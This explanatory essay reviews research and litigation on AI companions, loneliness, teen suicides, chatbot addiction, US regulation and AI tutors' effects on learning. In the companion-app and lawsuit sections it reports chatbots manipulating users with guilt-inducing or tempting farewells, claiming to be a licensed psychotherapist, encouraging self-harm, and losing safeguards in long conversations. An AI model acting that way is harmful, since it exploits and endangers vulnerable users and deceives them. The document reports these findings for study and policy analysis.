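Experimenters can also randomise AI use itself by paying people to stop. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A random half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the others for one day, while a browser extension blocked more than thirty services.

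Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. People in that group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. Two weeks after the break, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD. As in the British trial, general well-being and mood did not change.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. An assistant may therefore displace human contact without acting like a friend. If so, making chatbots less warm would not solve the problem. The break helped people who had held an account for longer, but daily time spent with AI made no difference to the benefit, which complicates the worry about heavy users.

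The effect is small and the evidence for it is not yet strong. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, an Argentine news report, says that the researchers had planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, and that only 74.3% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group. If the people who dropped out differed in how lonely they were, the comparison is not quite fair. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and all had agreed to do so for $40 a week. People who could not bear to give up a chatbot would not have signed up, so the results describe users who were not strongly attached to one.

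### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Some research supports companion chatbots. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, describes studies in which an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. *Ученые доказали способность ИИ-компаньонов снижать чувство одиночества*, a report by the Kyrgyz news site 24.kg, covers work by researchers at Durham, Cardiff and Manchester universities. They analysed five studies with 1,447 people in Britain and the United States, and found that companions reduced loneliness when users felt that the chatbot was attentive. These users also had a stronger sense of belonging and thought better of themselves. The benefit was greatest during temporary upheavals such as a house move or trouble at work.

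Feeling heard plausibly reduces loneliness, whoever is listening. But unless people are randomly assigned to an attentive chatbot, a link between the two could arise because people who are already less lonely feel heard more readily. Zhang and colleagues also describe the improvements in earlier studies as short-term, and a person can feel less alone at the end of a conversation but be no less lonely a month later.

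In a two-week study, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text a randomly chosen fellow student every day, talk to a chatbot called "Sam", or write one sentence a day in a journal (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). The team had designed Sam as an ideal supportive friend. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to Adevărul. Sam did no better than the journal, even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did.

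Sam did improve students' mood compared with journaling, which matches the brief improvement in the British trial. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and a chatbot never needs any. The students' choices fit this suggestion, since those with a human partner were the most likely to continue after the study ended.

A fellow student is a demanding comparison for a chatbot, however. The student, though a stranger, lives nearby, is going through the same upheaval and might become a real friend. Many lonely people have nobody to text, and their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be talking to no one. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says that students have many chances to meet people and that companions might do more for isolated older adults. A trial could test this by randomly offering such people either a chatbot companion or a weekly call from a volunteer, then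 asking them some months later how lonely they are.

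## Companion chatbots, teenagers and the law

People in the British trial spent less than an hour a week with a chatbot, and researchers paid them for it. Character.AI, the app whose users Zhang and colleagues surveyed, has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) takes these figures from a court filing by a group of American states. Over 2.1 million of the app's more than 21 million American accounts belong to people who gave an age under 18 when they registered. The real number may be higher, because children can lie about their age.

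### A product people use for its own sake

Two former Google employees founded Character.AI in November 2021. Users create most of its characters, which range from figures in films to invented boyfriends. By March 2023 the company had an audience but no revenue, and investors valued it at more than $1 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

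The time someone spends with a companion chatbot is not enough to tell whether it is good for them. Two hours a day on a fantasy adventure may be a hobby, like reading novels, or a habit that they can't break. Time spent looks like a reasonable measure of success because the conversation is the product, whereas a tutor is supposed to teach something that pupils can use after they close the app.

Character.AI lost money despite the time people spent on its app. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. That is roughly 70 cents per monthly user. Engagement can therefore be a poor proxy for profit as well as for welfare, because a company has to pay for the computing behind every reply.

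The Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) studied companion chatbots in the summer of 2026. Its *AI Chatbots* (2026) lists four design features that researchers associate with emotional harm: sycophancy, features that make a chatbot seem human, tactics that prolong conversations, and weak ways of helping people stop. Character.AI's characters had some humanlike features. A judge noted that they stuttered to convey nervousness and used sounds such as "Uhm", according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*.

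### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companion apps also discourage users from leaving. Researchers at the University of British Columbia found that when users tried to delete their Character.AI accounts, a pop-up warned them that they would lose "the love we shared" and their memories together (quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*). Somebody chose to display this fixed warning, whereas a chatbot's replies can surprise its developers.

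In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user on six popular apps, chat for a while and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or neglecting the chatbot, and others tried to tempt the user to stay with a secret or a photo. In some role-plays, the chatbot's character grabbed the user's arm.

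Five of the apps sold companionship or role-play, and on average they answered 37% of goodbyes with a tactic of this kind. The rate was 26.5% for Character.AI and 59% for PolyBuzz, the highest of the five. Flourish, an app designed to support well-being, never used one, so a chatbot can hold a friendly conversation without making it hard to leave.

The team then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. After a manipulative farewell, people continued the conversation up to 14 times as long as after a neutral one. They stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. In a final experiment, people who had encountered the tactics were more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it.

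A company that judges success by message count would see these farewells as an improvement, at least until customers left. The figure of 14 is less alarming than it sounds, because most people say little after a neutral goodbye. If they send a quarter of a message on average, 14 times as many is three or four. The participants also had no history with the chatbot. Someone who has confided in a character for a year might find a plea to stay harder to ignore, or might be so used to such pleas that they barely notice them.

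The audit cannot show that companies intended the manipulation. A model may have learned from romantic fiction, or from training that rewarded longer conversations, to cling when users say goodbye. The cause makes little difference to the user, and the developer can fix the fault either way.

### Grief when a companion changes

Users who stay can still lose their companion when the company alters it. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a 2026 paper in which De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. They compared the 30 days before and after Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and did the same for OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which led to the #keep4o protests.

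| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental health figures count posts containing terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", which people also use loosely, so a counted post is not a diagnosis.

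The rise in negative posts may partly reflect a change in who was posting. Suppose a forum usually has 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative. If an update brings 40 extra complaints a day and changes nothing else, the negative share rises from 13% to 38% (53 of 140 posts). Forum data can show that some people grieved and what they grieved for, but not what share of users grieved.

De Freitas says attachment to an AI can give people security and support, and he does not regard it as a problem in itself. He worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. The Replika case complicates matters for regulators. The company removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, but adult subscribers in other countries lost it too, and some felt that a partner had rejected them. Advance notice or a gradual change might have hurt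 them less. OpenAI announced its update beforehand and the negative reaction was smaller, but the products differ in so many ways that this is only weak evidence that notice helps.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI had failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship that made her son withdraw from his family, and had not responded properly when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. He was messaging a chatbot moments before he died, and it encouraged him to "come home" to it, according to court documents cited in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026).

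Garcia later told Congress that the chatbot had presented itself as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She also said the platform had no way to alert an adult when a teenager spent too long on it, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*.

The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway refused in 2025. Her decision let the case continue but did not establish that Garcia's account was true.

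No court decided that question. In January 2026 the defendants settled with Garcia and with the families in four other cases on undisclosed terms. A joint statement quoted by Legal Newsline credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. The company had announced in autumn 2025 that under-18s could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters. The settlement may have been right for the families, but it meant no trial would examine what the company had known about its young users.

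Character.AI still faces other claims. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 its chatbots encouraged users, some of them apparently children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce such replies. However, one reporter making a few attempts would probably miss a rare fault, and the company had added safeguards by the time of the test.

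### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They are suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parents also say OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

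OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court that November. News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025) reports that the company argued that ChatGPT did not directly cause the death and that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work.

OpenAI had acknowledged in August that ChatGPT may correctly refer a suicidal person to a helpline at first, but that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Long conversations are an ordinary way to use a chatbot, so it is harder to blame every such failure on misuse. The admission does not prove what happened to Adam Raine.

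The case has not reached a verdict. In early 2026 a San Francisco court grouped it with other cases against OpenAI under one judge. The group had 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), or 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that by July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In August the court approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families still pursuing their claims there in December.

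A transcript can prove what a chatbot wrote to someone, but it can rarely prove what that person would have done without the chatbot. Some of the many millions of people who use chatbots would have died by suicide even if chatbots did not exist, so we can't tell from a list of deaths whether chatbots raise or lower the total. Courts don't need to know this to decide whether a product was defective and whether the defect contributed to a particular death. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to attempt suicide has failed, even if it has comforted many others.

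### Whether people can be addicted to a chatbot

Lawyers and journalists often describe these teenagers as addicted. The University of British Columbia team, led by Karen Shen, examined 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to a chatbot or feared they might be. They compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including relapse and conflict with the rest of a person's life.

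Three patterns stood out: some people became absorbed in role-play and fantasy worlds, some became attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and some could not stop asking questions. About 7% of posts involved sexual or romantic fulfilment. People wrote that they could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, and neglected work, studies or relationships. One person had repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app. Some cut down by writing, drawing or playing games instead. For those who became attached to a chatbot, new relationships with people helped most.

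A 2026 review of 12 studies came to a more sceptical conclusion. It found no proof that people form true attachments to chatbots or that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. Both claims are hard to prove. Attachment in the psychological sense means more than fondness or sadness at a goodbye, and the British trial found evidence only of those. To show that an addiction is distinct, researchers must rule out that heavy use is a symptom of something else, such as depression or loneliness. If depression were the cause, clinicians would treat that, and the chatbot use might fade by itself.

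The Reddit posts can't settle this, because people chose whether to write them and Shen's team looked for those who described themselves as addicted. If one in a thousand of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users were addicted, that would be 12,000 people, easily enough to write 334 posts. If one in ten were addicted, there would be 1.2 million, and the posts might look the same. Many of the posters were lonely, but the sample has no comparison group of other users, so it can't show that loneliness made addiction more likely.

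The posts are good evidence that some people want to stop and struggle to, since even one detailed account is enough to show that this happens. Shen's team accepts that AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis, and the review's failure to find proof doesn't show that the problem is imaginary. So the two sides disagree mostly about what to call the problem and how common it is.

Whether heavy chatbot use is called an addiction matters less for welfare than whether people are worse off and can't change that. Someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app that does them no good is dependent on it, even if psychiatrists never recognise a disorder. The label does matter for treatment and law. It can lead a court to blame the product, or a parent to ban a harmless hobby. Milton and colleagues' survey suggests that tests made for other addictions may not fit chatbots.

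Researchers could learn more by following ordinary users over time. They could measure mood, sleep and friendships before people start using a companion, then see who loses control of their use and what happens when the companion is no longer available. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was a chance to study the effects of losing a companion, but it was missed unless somebody had surveyed the teenagers beforehand.

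### What the new laws require

American legislators have acted without waiting for such studies. In the first seven months of 2026, more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills, and 16 states passed one. JCOTS admits that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It still recommends legislation, because some of the harms are extreme and companies hold the data needed to find out. It cites the history of social media, where voluntary promises mostly failed and lawmakers who waited for conclusive evidence acted too late.

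California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring people at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps against sexually explicit material and, at least every three hours, display a reminder to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

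The reminder probably appears too rarely to do much. Someone who spends two hours a day on Character.AI, which the states say is the average, would not see it on a typical day. Telling people that a chatbot isn't human may not do much either, since warmth had its effect in the British trial even though most participants didn't think AI systems were conscious.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean either that more users are in danger or that the software has become better at detecting them. It also doesn't show whether anyone called the helpline, or what the chatbot wrote an hour later, when, by OpenAI's account, its safeguards may have weakened.

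In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry imposes no rules, but the companies' answers should come close to showing what they optimise and what they measure afterwards. Unlike outside researchers, the FTC can require companies to answer.

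Other measures focus on age. As introduced by two US senators in October 2025, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify users' ages. Ten of the chatbot bills that states passed in 2026 contain provisions for minors. Several states concentrated on children partly because a White House executive order discouraged burdensome state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS found documented harms among adults too and wants protection against the most extreme harms to cover everyone.

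State attorneys general are also using older consumer laws. On October 14, 2026, eight sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the suits.

| Measure | What it regulates | Information about outcomes |
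|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure and content, with some design rules for known minors | Yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| FTC inquiry | Nothing directly | Companies' own tests and monitoring |
| JCOTS recommendations | Mainly design, with disclosure to the public and researchers | Review of each law's effects after it passes |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Mainly age, with some disclosure and content rules | None built in |
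| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Design and marketing, if the states win | Evidence about alleged past harm |

None of these measures sets a target for users' welfare, such as less loneliness or fewer suicide attempts, and there is no good evidence yet that any of them works. In August 2026 JCOTS still called the available policies untested, so it wants legislators to check the results of whatever they pass. Since 16 states have acted and most others have not, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep or mental health between the two groups. The comparison will fail if companies apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, as Replika's owner did with a restriction prompted by Italy. American laws also leave out many users, since developing economies account for 55% of Character.AI's downloads.

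### Objections on access, privacy and speech

The objection about access is strongest for people with few alternatives. A gay teenager in a hostile town may have nobody else to talk to, and an isolated adult may lose a source of comfort because a regulator was worried about children. Excluding teenagers from one app doesn't give them friends, and they may move to a general chatbot, which JCOTS considers capable of the same harms, or to a small foreign app with no safeguards. Limiting guilt-inducing farewells and improving responses to suicidal users would avoid most of these problems because people could keep their companions.

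Privacy is harder to protect, since a company cannot treat children differently without finding out which users are children. It can ask for a date of birth, but children can lie. It can estimate age from behaviour, but that requires monitoring users. Or it can demand an identity document from everyone. Crisis procedures also require software to examine intimate conversations. Supporters can answer that the company already stores these conversations, so the extra intrusion is small.

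Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why that answer may not be enough. In December 2026 the company agreed to sell its platform, with adult users' chat histories, to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that a coalition of 42 attorneys general had opposed the sale of users' data. The buyer was formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder, and its contract named no investors. The assets for sale included the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, so a system that might have protected people also produced a sensitive record about them. The states said the proposed contract did not oblige the buyer to honour privacy promises or deletion requests.

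In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI responded that it was not selling data to a data buyer. It said that under-18s' accounts and data were excluded, and that adults' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their characters and histories. A court hearing on the sale was due on December 7 and 8. Deleting every chat would have protected users' secrets, but it would also have erased their companions' memories, and De Freitas's Reddit users show how much some people mind that loss. Character.AI could have respected both wishes by asking each adult whether to transfer or delete their history.

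The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argued in the Garcia case that the First Amendment must protect AI output as it protects expression made with any other tool. Adults have an interest in reading dark or erotic fiction that a chatbot helps them write, and a company that fears lawsuits may refuse far more than the law requires. JCOTS tries to reduce this risk by recommending rules about design instead of content. But the two overlap, since a chatbot that pressures users to stay when they say goodbye does so through what it says. If a legislature banned "emotionally manipulative" farewells, courts would have to decide which sentences count. It could instead require an app to end the session when the user says goodbye and to send nothing more until they return, which would not restrict what the characters say during the session.

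## AI tutors and what students can do without them

People want many things from a companion chatbot, but a mathematics tutor has one clear purpose, which is to teach pupils to do mathematics on their own. Researchers can test this by giving pupils an exam without the tutor. Records of AI use can't replace that exam because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, they mostly capture people using skills they already have and provide little evidence of whether people are forming new ones.

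### Practising with GPT-4 in Turkish schools

The best-known experiment of this kind involved about a thousand pupils in Turkish secondary schools. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots built on GPT-4, a 2023 model now long out of date. One group practised mathematics with "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used "GPT Tutor", which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only textbooks and notes. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

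Afterwards the pupils took an exam without AI. The table uses figures from Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

These are relative differences. If pupils with textbooks had averaged 50 marks in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 41.

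Neither chatbot taught pupils more than a textbook did, though a company that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both worked and that GPT Tutor worked extremely well. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", taking its answers instead of working them out. One of them, Alp Sungu, says in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the harm surprised him. GPT Tutor's hints largely prevented that harm, but a tutor should also improve learning.

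### A supervised tutor in British classrooms

A 2025 trial of a newer model had better results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online mathematics platform Eedi, reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil answered the first question on a topic wrongly, the platform offered help. It randomly assigned each pupil to receive either pre-written hints or chats, and randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM was instructed to ask guiding questions without revealing the answer, and a human tutor checked each of its messages before the pupil saw it.

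| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on a second try at the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because pupils had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Its ten-point lead over written hints is much more certain, although some of it may come from the extra time a chat takes.

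Google and Eedi were testing their own products. The result was also partly due to the human tutors, who changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often to adjust the pace because pupils lost patience with its questions. The trial therefore cannot show how LearnLM would do unsupervised. It also cannot show the effect of months of AI tutoring, since the same pupil might have a human tutor in one session and LearnLM in the next. The researchers recommend a longer trial in which each pupil keeps one kind of tutor and takes an outside exam.

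### After-school lessons in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested Microsoft Copilot in public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria. Pupils used the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, to practise English after school for six weeks. According to ICTworks, a website about technology in poorer countries, teachers started each session with a suggested prompt, helped pupils as they worked, and ended with a short reflection.

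De Simone and colleagues found that the programme raised scores on the final assessment by 0.31 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But according to a conference summary of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, the assessment covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English. Pupils would probably pick up some of both from six weeks with Copilot, even if their English did not improve.

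For the World Bank, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* and reproduced every result. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but the rerun does not show how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than from the teachers and the structured sessions.

### An ordinary chatbot and a test a week later

Most students use chatbots without a teacher's supervision. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied this kind of use among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. All the students then took a test without AI. About a week later, without warning,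 they had to take another test and write another essay, again without AI.

On the first test, students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and those who had been allowed it scored 7.2 points higher. On the second test, a week later, students without AI answered 50.0% correctly, and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations on the first test and 0.21 on the second.

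Both figures are somewhat uncertain. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and the gain falls to 0.15 SD when students who admitted doing so are excluded. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but its result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

The difference from Turkey probably has to do with the task. A pupil who copies the answer to an algebra problem skips the practice that would have taught them something. At Middlebury, AI reduced the work of writing, and students spent more of their time reading and searching for information. They also had little reason to rush, since they could not leave early. At home, a student who saves half an hour on an essay may spend it on something else.

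### Programmers and other learners

Some later results are unfavourable. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment at Anthropic by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored substantially worse on a test taken without it. Anthropic sells an AI system that writes code, so it had no commercial reason to look for this result. Among developers who used AI, those who asked it to explain its code did better than those who handed over the work or repeatedly asked it to fix errors.

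In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final stage than those who didn't. The people who asked may have done so because they were struggling, so this comparison is weaker evidence of harm than a randomised one.

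AI tutors have also succeeded outside the three trials above. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) mentions a specially designed tutor that taught university physics better than an active-learning class, a demanding comparison. Contractor and Reyes combined 24 estimates from 14 earlier studies and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. Structured tutoring by humans produces a gain of about 0.29 SD. The AI average combines very different tools, comparisons and subjects, so it is a poor guide to what any one chatbot will do for a particular student.

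### Students' beliefs about what they learned

At Middlebury, 88% of the students who used AI called it helpful for the task. Students with access to AI scored higher on the test than those without it but rated their own knowledge no higher, so a survey of self-rated knowledge would not have shown the improvement.

Students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. Using AI seems to have made their estimates more realistic, but they were judging a single short assignment and had just taken the test.

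Students also do not report their use accurately. According to the logs, 29% of the AI group had ChatGPT draft text for them, but only 17% reported this. This gap is a reason to be cautious about a survey cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, in which 54% of science and engineering students said they used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% said they used it as a shortcut to answers.

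### What separated the tutors that helped

Withholding answers often helps students learn. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool, for example by having the tool give hints or making learners take notes. In four of the six, learners steered towards doing their own thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In another, students learned no more from a more structured tutor than from ChatGPT. In the last, students given written advice pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did not score higher on the exam.

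But a tutor that withholds answers may still teach nothing extra, as happened with GPT Tutor, and the Middlebury students learned from a chatbot that would have written the whole essay if asked. Their learning seems to have depended on what they asked it to do. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to sort the AI users into groups, then compared each group with students who had no AI.

| How students used ChatGPT | First essay, with AI allowed | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later, without AI |
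|---|---|---|---|
| To do the work for them | +1.50 SD | −0.14 SD | −0.24 SD |
| Both ways | +0.89 SD | +0.25 SD | +0.28 SD |
| To help them do it themselves | +0.09 SD | +0.23 SD | +0.24 SD |

A teacher who marked only the first essay would have given the highest grades to the students who probably learned least. Contractor and Reyes suggest that a student who cares about the grade has less reason to study when a chatbot writes the essay, because understanding the topic no longer improves the essay. When the chatbot explains the topic instead, they suggest, the student learns more from each minute of reading.

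The table is only suggestive. Students chose how to use the chatbot, and more motivated students may have chosen differently. Only 9% of the AI users, about six people, had it do all the work. None of the differences a week later is statistically reliable on its own.

Other studies suggest the same, though. Among Chinese secondary school pupils, Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as classmates who didn't use it scored just as well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised. Stronger signs were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The contestants may have used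 AI to practise harder, and the other users may have used it to avoid practice.

A good tutor therefore leaves the learner to do whatever the exam will later require, and helps with the rest. Training on pupils' ratings may not produce such a tutor. In the British trial, one of the human tutors described pupils who had found the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it. A tutor trained on pupils' approval would probably learn to stop asking. Sometimes that would be right, since a pupil who gives up in frustration learns nothing, but a developer cannot tell from approval alone whether a question was useful or tedious.

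### Doctors who got used to AI

Skilled adults may lose an ability they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and from then on switched it on or off depending on the date.

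The researchers looked at colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000. In the three months before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648 examinations. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter for *Fortune*, that the result surprised him, and suggested that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

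That may be so, but the study cannot establish it, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. It compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the adjustment cannot account for differences that the clinics did not record.

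The workload also rose. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Hurried doctors might miss more, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could also explain the result. A better study would introduce AI at randomly chosen clinics and compare their doctors' unaided work with that of doctors at the other clinics over the same months.

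*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
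|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, so the doctors had apparently neither learned from it nor lost skill. This doesn't prove that AI is harmless, because the less experienced doctors had another year or more of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill, and some did only a few examinations in that phase.

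Both results could be correct. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The Polish figures support this reading, because the doctors had decades of experience and did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period, so they had plenty of practice. If AI caused the fall, it probably made them less attentive rather than making them forget what an adenoma looks like.

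### Whether a lost skill matters

Losing a skill may seem harmless if the tool is always there. Many people who own a calculator have forgotten long division and are no worse off. On this view, the Turkish exam was artificial, because today's pupils will have a chatbot for the rest of their lives. Denton and colleagues grant that handing over routine work can, in principle, free people for more creative work.

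The argument works for calculators because they are cheap, reliable and available everywhere. It also works for the shopkeeper who has a chatbot write her invoice program, as long as she can tell whether the invoices are right. It is weaker where people need the skill to notice the tool's mistakes, which is why Bastani and colleagues (2025) consider learning critical. Denton and colleagues note the irony that relying on AI may erode the expertise people need to supervise it. They cite a year-long study in which AI first made cancer specialists more productive, but their expertise then gradually declined.

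A tool's reliability depends on the task. LearnLM made only five factual errors in 3,617 messages, but Eedi had given it the question and an explanation of the pupil's misconception. People who ask a chatbot about their own problems rarely supply the right answer. Users can also lose access to a tool, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

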